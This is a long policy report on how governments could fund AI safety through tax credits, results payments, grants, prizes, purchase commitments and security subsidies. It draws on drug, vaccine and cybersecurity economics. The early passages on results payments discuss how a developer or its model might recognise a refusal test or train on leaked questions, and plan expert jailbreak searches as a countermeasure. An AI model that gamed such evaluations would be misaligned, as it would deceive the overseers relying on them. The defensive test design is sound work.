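| Amount | $50 million in cash |
| Delay | Half when A passes, half two years later if its best model at that time passes a new test |
| Clawback | A repays the first half with interest and a penalty if it hid a failure or trained on leaked questions |

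The harmless questions ensure that A can't pass by blocking every biology question, much as Rwanda's quality scores discouraged clinics from rushing patients through. Using ordinary accounts makes it harder for A's staff, or the model itself, to recognize the test. To show that it did not change the questions afterward, the evaluator could publish a cryptographic hash of them in advance, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Anthropic already uses hashes for flaws it has not yet disclosed.

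If a model is tested on 1,000 dangerous requests, one that helps with 0.5% of such requests will meet the 1% limit about 99% of the time, while one that helps with 2% will meet it about 1% of the time. With only 100 requests, the worse model would pass about 40% of the time. These figures assume that each request is independent, but in practice one good jailbreak can work on many requests, so the evaluator should also pay experts to search for one.

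Suppose meeting the target would cost Developer A $80 million and bring it $50 million from fewer scandals and easier sales. A would need at least $30 million of public money, but a 25% credit would provide only $20 million. If A expects a 90% chance of passing, and then an 80% chance of earning the second half of the $50 million payment for results, that payment is worth about $38 million to it at a discount rate of 8%, so it would go ahead. Developer B would receive the same cash despite its losses, although it would have to pay for the work first.

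The government would waste its $50 million if A would have met the target anyway. Officials could reduce that risk by measuring current models first and setting the target well above their scores. But if they raised the target each year to match the latest scores, developers would have a reason to hold back, as they do under a credit that uses last year's spending as its base. Officials would do better to announce the targets for several years at once.

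## Choosing between tax credits, grants, prizes and purchase commitments

A government can pay a developer for blocking requests about biological weapons because officials can define the target in advance. No one can define a similar target for a theory of why an AI model that is honest in training stays honest elsewhere, so the government has to fund work like that before it knows whether there will be a result, and someone has to choose the recipients.

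A grant pays a chosen team for planned work. A prize pays whoever first, or best, meets a published goal. An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it or top up its price if it meets set terms. Five questions help decide between these instruments and a tax credit:

| Question | 25% tax credit | Grant | Prize | Purchase commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
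| Who picks the projects? | The developer | Reviewers | Anyone who enters | The supplier |
| Who loses money if a project fails? | The developer, 75%; the government, 25% | The government | The entrant | The supplier |
| Must officials define success in advance? | No, only the kind of work | No | Yes | Yes, in detail |
| Can the result stay private? | Yes, unless the law requires publication | Yes, but funders often want publication | Only if the judges keep it secret | Yes, if buyers need only the product |
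| Who can receive the money? | Firms that owe tax, unless it is refundable | Almost anyone | Anyone who can pay for the work first | Suppliers that can pay for production first |

Suppose an idea costs $2 million to try and has a 10% chance of working. With grants, the government pays for ten attempts per success on average, which costs $20 million. A prize would also have to be about $20 million to make entering worth the risk. If researchers can recognize ideas with a 10% chance of working but grant reviewers choose ideas with a 5% chance, grants cost $40 million per success and the prize is cheaper. But a university group without $2 million can't enter, however large the prize.

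Universities and nonprofits generally owe no income tax, so they could use a credit only if Congress paid it in cash. Even then, a credit covering 25% of the cost would do little for a group that cannot raise the other 75%. They can benefit indirectly when a developer hires them, but then the developer chooses the topic and may control publication.

Relying on private sponsors can change what researchers publish. The economist Sabrina Howell reviews her research in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, including a study of 22 American universities. Researchers who lost federal funding published less and became twice as likely to appear as inventors on patents, partly because companies replaced the government as funders and used contracts to claim the results.

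### Choosing whom to fund

A grant program can fail by funding bad projects or by funding projects so good that someone else would have paid for them. Economists call the second problem crowding out, because public money replaces private money instead of adding to it.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied US Department of Energy grants to small companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win. The lowest-ranked winners and highest-ranked losers were therefore likely to be similar, so Howell could attribute later differences between them to the grant. A first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital, an increase of nine percentage points according to the National Academies.

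Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, extended the earlier work with census records. A first grant of up to $150,000 increased a company's employment by about 19% and its revenue by 15%. The effect on patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them, is less certain. The estimate is about 250% in the 2019 report, but at least 30% in the National Academies' account of the 2017 study.

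Larger follow-up grants of up to $1 million were much less effective per dollar than the first-round grants and had no measurable effect on company growth. Almost 40% of first-round winners did not apply for one, and a disproportionate number of these companies had already raised venture capital. Each earlier award a company had won reduced the effect of a new one on patents by 20%, and among larger companies that won often, grants seemed to replace private investment.

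Developers A and B are more like those frequent winners than like the small companies that gained most, so a safety grant program should favor new groups and start with small awards. It should also keep applications short. A Department of Energy application could occupy one or two employees full time for two months, staff time that a small safety nonprofit could hardly spare.

The topics should be broad too. The NBER review describes an experiment in which the US Air Force ran two kinds of competition side by side. In the narrow competitions, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft, and in the open ones, companies could propose anything it might need. Winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a company's technology and led to more patents and venture capital, while winning a narrow one had no measurable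 effect.

Letting private investors choose does not guarantee better projects. In the United States, tax credits for angel investors, who put their own money into young companies, increased the number of these investments by about 18% but did not appear to create high-tech firms or jobs. Some of the extra deals came from insiders or relatives who would have invested anyway and now called their stakes angel investments.

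### When the benefits appear elsewhere

Evidence from health research supports grants for exploratory work. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) studied the US National Institutes of Health, which funds applications in order of their scores until the money runs out. Some research areas happen to have more projects just above the cutoff than others, so they get a windfall unrelated to their promise. The researchers compared later patenting by drug and biotechnology companies across areas with larger and smaller windfalls.

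An extra $10 million of NIH funding produced 2.7 additional company patents. The researchers counted all related private patents, including those that did not build on NIH work, so this figure is net of any company research that the grants displaced. Half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant addressed, so a prize for progress on a single disease would have missed much of the benefit.

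Unexpected results are less reliably good in AI, because safety research can also make models more capable. The agency would need to review sensitive results before publication. Patents are also a poor measure of whether a safety method reduces risk.

Public grants for AI safety may displace philanthropic funding more than company spending. Fox (2025) estimated in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that the world spends at most $400 million a year on alignment. Fox proposed a government-backed Global Alignment Fund and calculated that 11 countries could increase the total almost tenfold by adding 1% to their research budgets. Philanthropists have greatly increased their giving to AI safety since then, so a public fund should support work they neglect.

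Developers also fund outsiders, on a smaller scale. The industry's AI Safety Fund gave just over $5 million to 11 recipients, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credit on the company's training service for research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

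### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applicants, spent several weeks helping them improve their plans, and funded 60 projects after expert review. The average award was about £450,000.

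The Alignment Project's awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing time. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) states that the institute normally pays monthly in arrears after a report on milestones. The public therefore bears most of the risk that an idea fails, but the institute can stop paying a team that does no work.

The projects would be hard to support with a tax credit. The nonprofit LawZero is building an AI system that proposes and checks hypotheses but has as few goals of its own as possible. Economists led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A Stanford team is testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. None of these teams could promise a result that an auditor could verify after a year.

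Results are only beginning to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on training models with alignment material before the final stage of training, acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites work that Bergemann and colleagues published on their topic the same year. Papers are weak evidence that risk has fallen, and joint funding makes it hard to tell what the public money added.

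The program's future is uncertain. In February the institute promised a new round for the summer. By August, however, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar program was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Members of the team that ran the fund had meanwhile left to start Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a later grant, with a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate of OpenAI's gift, the $160 million total is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to the decision, while the institute announced its awards five months after the application deadline. A philanthropist can move faster partly because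 it doesn't have to run a fair competition among 800 applicants.

Resolution's founders argue that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them experimental, and that it's easier to warn the public from outside. If they are right, a tax credit would mostly fund more of the same approaches, while grants would add variety. They also concede that experienced researchers are scarce and that Resolution may worsen the shortage for others. With so few researchers available, more grants would need to include money for training, or they would mainly move people between employers.

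### An American grants bill without money

The U.S. congressional bill *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (H.R. 6402, 2025) would have the National Academy of Sciences set up a grant program for safe AI. The Academy would first consult industry, universities and the public on guiding principles. Within a year, it would send Congress a detailed plan covering how to choose recipients, how to check whether they had delivered and how much money to request.

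The bill appropriates nothing, so even if it passed, Congress would have to vote again before anyone received a grant, and the first grants would probably be two years away. Representative Kevin Kiley of California introduced it on December 3, 2025, and the House sent it to its science committee the same day. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* showed no further action by June 2026. A 2023 bill with the same title had a Democratic co-sponsor, according to LegiScan's *US HB6088* (2023), and also stalled in committee.

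### Prizes

Prizes work best when judges can recognize success easily and officials do not know who is likely to achieve it. In 2004 the US defense research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a desert course of about 140 miles. No vehicle got further than eight miles, so DARPA did not award the prize. It doubled the prize for 2005, and five vehicles finished. Judges did not need expert interpretation to tell whether a vehicle had completed the course. Universities could enter because sponsors helped pay for the vehicles.

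Few AI safety problems have a clear test for awarding a prize. Axiotes and Bolland (2023), writing for the Adam Smith Institute, a British think tank, proposed cash prizes for open questions such as how to stop larger models from hallucinating. A judge would have to decide how few false statements count as success, and on which questions. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to solve that problem without a prize.

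A small contest can collect ideas for vaguer problems. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* records a $75,000 grant for a contest on the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI system that does not resist being switched off. A contest of that size may attract a good essay from an unknown researcher, but it can't pay for a year of experiments.

A prize could also lead a company to reveal something it already knows. If Developer A has privately found a reliable way to detect deception, a research credit pays it nothing more for sharing the method. A $20 million prize that requires publication might lead A to share it, provided that secrecy is worth less than $20 million to A.

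Arbel would also award prestige, through a Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal for perhaps three organizations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices. The medal is modeled on the Baldrige Award for quality management, which carries no cash. Arbel cites an analysis that found the Baldrige Award produced benefits of about $820 for every dollar of cost. However, the US agency that oversees the award commissioned the analysis, and companies that compete for a quality award may have been improving anyway. A medal would cost little enough to try, but the Baldrige ratio doesn't show how much it would improve AI safety.

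### How a purchase commitment works

The best-known advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies hesitated to build factories to supply poor countries because buyers could bargain the price down once the factories existed, leaving the companies unable to recover their investment. Donors offered a premium on the first doses in return for a lower long-term price (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011, *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*).

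In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain how the program worked:

- A company signed a ten-year contract to supply a fixed number of doses a year at no more than $3.50 each.
- The donors projected a need for 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million, or 15%, secured 15% of the fund, which was $225 million.
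- The company collected that money as a subsidy on its first doses and then had to keep selling at the capped price.

The link to capacity is important because a simple subsidy per dose would let a lone supplier build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010 and later promised more. By 2018 the vaccine reached nearly half the children in eligible countries, a higher rate than worldwide. Kremer and colleagues report an estimate that it saved 700,000 lives.

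The number of those lives saved by the commitment itself is disputed. Suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials when donors pledged the money, so it probably did more to build factories than to start research. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the program, admit that nobody knows what would have happened without it. They compare it with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international organization bought without such a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage caught up with the world rate almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did, which would mean that 67 million more infants received the vaccine. But they compare it with only one other vaccine, and pneumococcal disease was already declining in poor countries, so the health gain may be smaller than the estimate implies.

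Critics also argued that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Both companies stayed when the price fell to $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less from the start. Kremer and colleagues reply that losing a supplier is far worse than overpaying one. They calculate that $3.50 was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse, although that threshold depends on how else donors would have used the savings.

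### What would a government buy?

Belfer Center's *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development* (2021) suggests extending the idea to climate technology, computing and autonomous vehicles. All of these involve goods that someone has to manufacture. Most AI safety research produces methods, software or data, which cost almost nothing to copy once they exist. There are no doses to count, and the government could pay once and publish the result. (Health services that buy antibiotics by subscription face a similar problem and pay for access instead of volume.)

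A one-time payment is most clearly suited to a shared dataset. If the government bought a large collection of attempts to defeat safeguards, every developer could use it, and the government would not need to buy more until attackers changed their methods.

Outside testing is more like a vaccine, because every new model needs its own tests and each test uses scarce experts and computers. Suppose a government expects a need for 200 independent tests a year and commits $200 million. An evaluator that promises capacity for 30 tests a year would secure 15% of the fund, or $30 million, on top of a capped fee, so it could hire staff before it had customers.

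The vaccine program also required countries to pay part of the price, which in principle stops donors from buying a product that meets the specification but nobody wants. This check would work badly for AI tests if developers were the customers, since they may prefer lenient tests. It would work better if the copayment came from public agencies that need to know whether a model is safe to use.

The contract would also need a precise description of a good test. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends specifications for the most demanding security testing and protocols for auditing AI companies. It discloses that three contributors work for Irregular, which sells these services and could gain from the recommendations. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies may lobby for product specifications that include their own approach and exclude their rivals'. Officials should therefore take advice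 from sellers but leave the final wording to people who don't sell tests. A ten-year contract would be much too long for AI, so the commitment should fix the capacity for perhaps two or three years and let officials update the tests.

### Paying the buyers of certified AI

Arbel's proposed 10% credit for customers of certified AI could cost far more than a credit for safety work. If Developer A sold $10 billion of certified services a year, the credit would cost $1 billion, eight times as much as a 25% credit on all of A's safety spending. It would also stop putting pressure on rivals once every leading developer was certified.

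Someone would also have to issue the certificates. Ball (2025) proposes private certifiers that the government authorizes and supervises. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Combining that protection with Arbel's credit would reward the same certificate twice, and the protection would weaken one of a developer's reasons to prevent misuse. If Congress adopted the credit, it could leave the protection out.

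Giving certified services a preference in public procurement is cheaper because agencies already buy AI. With a 5% preference, an agency would choose a certified service at $104 million over an uncertified one at $100 million, paying $4 million more. It would pay nothing extra if the certified service was already the cheapest. The effect on developers depends on how much they want government business.

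Arbel's proposed AI Safety Charter would give safety leaders priority in federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. He points to the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to leading developers. The government can use buying power on that scale for aims other than safety, so the criteria should be public and the certifier independent of the purchasing agency. Simpler compliance also needs care, since it could exempt a company from checks that made it safe.

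### Matching the instrument to the work

| Kind of work | Suggested instrument | Reason | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory alignment research | Small grants on open topics, with larger ones for teams that make progress | Nobody can define success in advance, and many capable groups owe no tax | Replacing philanthropy or bidding up pay |
| Evaluation tools | Grants to develop them, then a commitment to buy tests | Development is uncertain, but testing needs steady capacity | Sellers shape the specification |
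| Safeguards in products | Payments for verified results, with a preference in procurement | Developers know how to build them, and outsiders can test some of them | Developers neglect whatever the test omits |
| Security | A tax credit above a fixed base, with bounties for confirmed flaws | Developers must protect their own systems and cannot publish every defense | Claims for ordinary corporate security |
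| Shared datasets | One contract or grant, with publication or controlled access | Copies cost almost nothing, so the public needs to pay only once | Developers train on data meant for testing |

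## Learning from incentives for neglected drug research

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model their safety credit on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidizes drugs for rare diseases that companies had neglected. Developing a drug costs roughly as much for 5,000 patients as for 5 million, so a company may lose money on a treatment even when its benefits to society would more than justify the cost. Safety work can also be unprofitable for a company but worth funding for society.

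*The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) reports that American regulators approved 10 drugs for rare diseases in the decade before the Act and 274 between 2006 and 2015. The Act did not cause the whole increase, since drug prices rose over the same period and advances in genetics let companies design treatments for smaller groups of patients. The Act also combined its tax credit with several other benefits, most of which an AI safety credit would lack.

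### What the Act offers

The tax credit originally covered 50% of the cost of clinical trials, and companies could deduct the other half. At the 35% corporate tax rate that applied until 2017, $1 of trials cost a profitable company 32.5 cents, compared with 65 cents without the credit. The 2017 tax law cut the credit to 25% and the corporate rate to 21%, so $1 of trials now costs 59 cents, compared with 79 cents without the credit.

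The second benefit is market exclusivity. For seven years after approving an orphan drug (one for a rare disease), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot approve a competitor's version for the same disease. Competitors can still sell a different drug for that disease. *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases* recounts that Congress at first protected only drugs without patents, but extended exclusivity to all orphan drugs in 1985.

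The FDA also waives its application fee, which can exceed $3 million according to *Special FDA designations for drug development*, and offers research grants and advice on designing trials. A later law protects revenue by delaying price negotiations with Medicare, the US health program for older people, which negotiates the prices of some drugs after they have been on sale for several years. According to Morgan Lewis' *Orphan Drugs Big Breaks* (2025), the countdown to negotiation for a rare-disease drug now starts only when the FDA approves it for a disease that is not rare.

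### Which parts worked

The most detailed evidence comes from *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006), an early version of a study published in 2008. Yin compared 1,023 rare diseases with 148 uncommon diseases that had too many patients to qualify for the Orphan Drug Act's incentives. Between 1983 and 1985, new trials rose from 16 to 49 for the rare diseases and from 24 to 26 for the others. Yin estimates that the Act increased new trials for rare diseases by 68% over the period to 1994.

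In the first three years, the number of new trials was 182% higher than it would otherwise have been, but the effect later fell by more than half. It faded most for the rarest diseases, which suggests that companies were mainly finishing drugs they had shelved. The number of trials for rare diseases with more than 100,000 patients stayed high, but that group contained only nine diseases, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically clear.

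*Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) concludes that tax credits are less effective in markets with little potential revenue, because they lower a company's costs without raising its sales.

Yin's estimates cover the Act as a whole, but he attributes most of the effect to the tax break because exclusivity added little for drugs that already had patents. Exclusivity extended the effective patent life of new orphan drugs by only 0.8 years on average, according to *Ethical imperatives of timely access to orphan drugs*. Bagley and colleagues cite a study in which exclusivity outlasted the patents of 50% of orphan drugs approved from 1985 to 1994, but only 18% of those approved from 2005 to 2014. Some of the later patents may have been too weak to keep competitors out, in which case exclusivity still mattered. The fee waiver is too small to explain much, given the estimate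 Yin cites of $800 million to develop each drug that reaches the market.

The 2017 cut to the credit should better isolate its effect, because exclusivity did not change. In BioCentury's *Not so bad*, drug developers and policy scholars predicted little effect on investment, since companies could still charge high prices. But Yang's master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction* (2022), found a negative association between the cut and the number of orphan drugs in development. This evidence is inconclusive, because it comes from one thesis and the same law also changed the corporate tax rate.

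If the whole 68% increase came from a credit that halved the cost of trials, trials rose by about 14% for every 10% fall in cost, far more than the 3% that studies of general research credits find for large firms. This supports Arbel's argument that a targeted credit can redirect research even at rich companies. With the same response, a 25% credit would lead Developer A to add about $135 million of safety work to a $400 million budget, instead of the $20 million to $30 million in the cautious forecast. But a drug company that completes its trials can sell the drug at a high price for years, and Developer A usually has nothing comparable to sell.

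### How companies split diseases

The Orphan Drug Act first defined an orphan drug as one whose developer could not reasonably expect to recover its costs from American sales. Companies found this difficult and expensive to prove, and few responded to the Act. In 1984 Congress added a limit of 200,000 patients, based on the number of Americans with narcolepsy or multiple sclerosis. The new rule was easy to apply, but it gave companies a reason to divide common diseases into rare ones.

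Yin gives the example of Spheramine, which received orphan status as a treatment for late-stage Parkinson's disease, although Parkinson's as a whole is too common to qualify. Once the FDA approves a drug for a small group, doctors can also prescribe it to other patients, but the company cannot advertise those uses.

Some subgroups are medically real, so Yin looked for patterns that better medicine alone would not explain. Trials for rare subgroups grew much faster among diseases just too common to qualify (200,000 to 500,000 patients) than among more common diseases. After diseases such as AIDS outgrew the limit, trials for the diseases as a whole fell by about 30%, while trials for their rare subgroups nearly quadrupled. Yin estimates that about 25% of the trials the Act produced were for artificial subgroups. At least 10% would have taken place anyway under another label.

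Genetics has since made it easier to define subgroups. Bagley and colleagues report that 16% of orphan approvals from 2009 to 2015 were for groups of patients who shared a biological marker. Many of these drugs help patients, but some might have been profitable without a subsidy. *The US Orphan Drug Act* found that at least 9% of orphan drugs had become blockbusters, usually defined as drugs with annual sales above $1 billion. Companies had also revived at least 14 discontinued products as orphan drugs.

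An AI safety credit would similarly tempt Developer A to describe general preference training as training to refuse weapons requests. Yin suggests that drug companies could repay part of their subsidy once sales outside the approved group reach a set level. Congress could adapt this idea to software. Suppose A receives a $10 million credit for a $40 million interpretability tool, and two years later 75% of the tool's logged use has been for ordinary debugging. A would repay $7.5 million. But to avoid repayment, A might keep its product teams from using a tool that makes their work safer.

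### Vouchers for faster review

A priority review voucher rewards a company after its drug is approved instead of paying for the trials. Congress created the first vouchers in 2007 for tropical diseases and added a program for rare childhood diseases in 2012. To earn a childhood-disease voucher, a company needs approval for a drug that qualifies for priority review and contains a new active ingredient (Global Genes' *Trump Signs Legislation to Reauthorize PRV Program* (2026)). The company can sell the voucher to another company or use it for a different drug, which cuts the FDA's review from the usual 12 months to about six, according to BioSpace's *Rare Pediatric Disease Vouchers Reauthorized, PBM Reform Funded*.

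Companies buy vouchers to launch a drug sooner. If a drug will earn $400 million a year and its patent expires on a fixed date, launching six months earlier is worth roughly $200 million. Recent sale prices are close to that figure. Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell a voucher for $190 million after the FDA awarded it in September 2026, though about half of the net proceeds will go to the former owners of a business called RTTI. RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M* reports a similar price for Denali's voucher. Vouchers therefore give small companies cash without a direct payment from the Treasury. Part of the burden falls on the FDA, which must hurry its review of a drug that may not be urgent.

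Evidence that vouchers lead to new research is weak. Novartis earned the first tropical-disease voucher in 2009 for a malaria drug it already sold in other countries. Hwang and colleagues (2019) found that the childhood-disease program did not change how many new drugs entered trials, although more drugs moved from the first phase of testing to the second. The FDA has awarded 63 childhood-disease vouchers across 47 diseases (Fierce Pharma, *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill*, 2026), but some of those drugs would probably have reached patients anyway.

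The childhood-disease voucher program lapsed in December 2024, and Congress revived it on February 3, 2026, through September 30, 2029. Akin's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* (2026) notes that the law also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, to report within five years on whether the vouchers work. Its findings could arrive as late as 16 months after the program expires. Drugs often take a decade to develop, so companies will discount a reward that may not exist when they finish.

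A separate voucher program depended even more on its sponsor, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary. Under him, the agency awarded 22 vouchers for drugs that served national priorities, and companies could not sell them. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that the agency has awarded none since Makary left in May. The health department says the pilot is continuing.

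An AI voucher would need a compulsory review that developers wanted to shorten, and no US statute requires developers to get a model approved before release. Even if one did, the voucher would reward safety work by speeding up the release of another model, which could offset some of the safety benefit if developers were racing each other. If the voucher were sold, the faster review would also go to whichever developer valued speed most.

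### Paying for antibiotics that hospitals rarely use

Doctors save new antibiotics for infections that older drugs can't treat, so a valuable antibiotic may sell very little. *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery* says that patents steer companies toward variations on existing drugs and away from fields with difficult biology, including antibiotics.

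Some governments pay for early-stage research. CARB-X, a partnership based at Boston University, has used money from governments and charities to support more than 100 projects since 2016, taking them as far as the first tests in people. But early funding doesn't create demand for the finished drug. The American company Achaogen received substantial public funding for its antibiotic plazomicin and won approval in 2018. It sold less than $1 million of the drug that year and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

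The GAIN Act of 2012 gives qualifying antibiotics five more years of exclusivity in the United States. The extra years are worth little when sales are low. An antibiotic that earns $5 million a year gains at most $25 million, and nothing if a patent would have kept competitors out anyway. The first three drugs to benefit, all approved in 2014, had entered human trials before Congress passed the law, so the extra exclusivity did not prompt their development.

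In 2022, England's National Health Service began an experiment in which it pays Pfizer and Shionogi up to £10 million a year each for access to an antibiotic, regardless of how much doctors prescribe. To set the payments, officials considered benefits to people who never take the drugs, such as having a reserve treatment if resistance spreads. A UK-wide version followed in 2024, with payments of £5 million to £20 million a year depending on the drug's value.

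The English contracts give companies a steady income without encouraging overuse. They are not yet evidence that subscriptions lead to new antibiotics, because both drugs were already on the market. The British market is also too small to pay for a drug's development by itself.

### What carries over to AI safety

The drug system has several features that AI safety lacks:

| Feature for drugs | Closest AI equivalent | What is missing |
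|---|---|---|
| A defined product | A particular safeguard, such as a filter for weapons requests | Much alignment research produces methods, not products |
| A regulator's verdict | A pass from an independent evaluator | Agreed tests, and a legal consequence for failing |
| Exclusivity | A patent on a safety method | A way to detect its use in a rival's private training |
| Revenue after approval | Extra sales or a public subscription | Customers who will pay to protect other people |

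The last row matters most for a tax credit. Suppose a safety project costs $100 million and brings a developer $40 million in private benefits. With a 25% credit, the developer still loses $35 million, and even the original 50% orphan drug credit would leave it $10 million short. Yin's finding about small markets suggests that a credit would do least for protection against rare catastrophes, where developers have the least to gain. It should work better for safeguards whose private benefits nearly cover their cost. It might also bring quick results if developers have shelved promising safety methods, as drug companies had shelved drugs in 1983.

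Narotzki notes that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in the first draft of their proposal, accept that AI safety has no clear endpoint like a drug approval. They would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refine them as the field matures. That is reasonable for a credit, since waiting for perfect measurements would leave the work without support. But officials running the Orphan Drug Act's credit could rely on the FDA to test the final product and reject a useless drug, so most companies could not profit from one. An AI developer could collect an AI safety credit for years without producing anything useful.

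Like a results payment, an AI equivalent of drug approval would need a precise target and an independent evaluator. It would also need the power to withhold something the developer wants, since drug approval has force because a company cannot sell without it. The AI approval would also have to expire, because a safeguard that works on this year's model may fail on the next one or against a new attack, whereas a pill stays the same for decades.

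Exclusivity suits AI safety less well than drugs, because the public wants every developer to use a good safety method. As a compromise, Arbel proposes that the inventor could patent the method but would have to license it to everyone at a modest, nondiscriminatory royalty. Suppose a method costs $60 million to develop and four rivals each pay $5 million a year for three years. The inventor recovers its costs, and all five developers can use the method. But a rival might use the method secretly, or forgo it, to avoid the royalty. The government could remove that temptation by paying the royalties itself, at a cost of $60 million in this example.

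The antibiotic subscription is easier to adapt, since some safety tools are also valuable mainly as a reserve. A government could pay a research group $10 million a year to maintain a free tool that checks AI models for signs of deception. The contract would require the group to make the tool work on each leading model within 30 days of the model's release, and payments would stop if the tool fell behind. The group's income would not depend on how many developers used the tool or how often it found a problem.

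## Subsidizing security for model weights

A developer has a stronger commercial reason to pay for security than for most other safety work. Its main asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. After a theft, the developer could lose customers and its technical lead. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting former intelligence staff to protect themselves.

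But much of the damage from a theft would fall on other people. RAND (2024), a research organization that studies national security, points out that a thief could use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The thief would also avoid the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and pay only to run the model. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief who used A's model to attack hospitals might never compete for A's customers, so the harm would hardly affect A's profits. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) gives this kind of spillover as a reason companies can rationally spend too little on cybersecurity.

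### The 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, calculate how much a firm should spend to protect its own information. Let E be the firm's expected loss without extra security, which is the chance of a successful attack times the damage. In one version of the model, each extra dollar removes the same proportion, k, of the remaining risk. If the firm spends z, its total cost is

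E × e^(−kz) + z

The firm should stop when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, so kE × e^(−kz) = 1. Solving for z and dividing by E gives

z / E = ln(kE) / (kE)

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/e, or 36.8%, when kE equals e (about 2.718). The firm should therefore never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on security. It should spend a smaller share when security works very well, because a little is enough, or very badly, because most of it isn't worth buying.

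Gordon and Loeb find the same limit for a second class of functions, in which spending z divides the chance of a breach by (αz + 1)^β. The most a firm should spend is then (β / (β + 1))^(β + 1) of its expected loss, which is 25% when β is 1 and approaches 37% as β grows.

Suppose a theft would cost Developer A $1 billion, and the chance of one this year is 10% without extra security. A's expected loss is $100 million. If every $25 million of security halves the remaining risk, A should spend $36.8 million. The table shows what happens when society also counts losses to outsiders:

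| Expected loss to outsiders | 37% limit on total expected loss | Best spending | Chance of theft that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $36.8 million | $36.8 million | 3.6% |
| $100 million | $73.6 million | $61.8 million | 1.8% |
| $300 million | $147 million | $86.8 million | 0.9% |
| $900 million | $368 million | $119.8 million | 0.4% |

The limit rises in proportion to the total loss, but the best level of spending rises more slowly because each halving of the risk prevents less damage than the one before. In the last row, the best level of spending for society is more than A's entire expected loss.

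In the third row, A bears a quarter of the total loss, so the ideal subsidy is 75%. A 25% credit would lead A to add $10.4 million of security, about a fifth of the $50 million gap. Even that may be optimistic, since A would add less than $3 million with the elasticity of 0.3 that economists found for research at large firms.

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and national assets from their model, the cases that matter most here. They also assume that a firm can buy security in small amounts. If A first had to spend $30 million on a secure building, it would buy nothing, because the $36.8 million of security it would otherwise buy saves it only $27 million after paying for that security. Society would still gain about $247 million if A put up the building and spent the best amount on security.

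Their model also suggests why a developer might give up on stopping foreign intelligence services. In one example, with $400,000 at stake, a firm should invest only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. Above that range, protection reduces the risk too little to justify its cost.

### When one company's security depends on another's

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) study companies that can suffer from each other's carelessness. In their example, two airlines decide whether to screen baggage for bombs. Screening costs 185, and an explosion costs 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb onto its own plane and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline.

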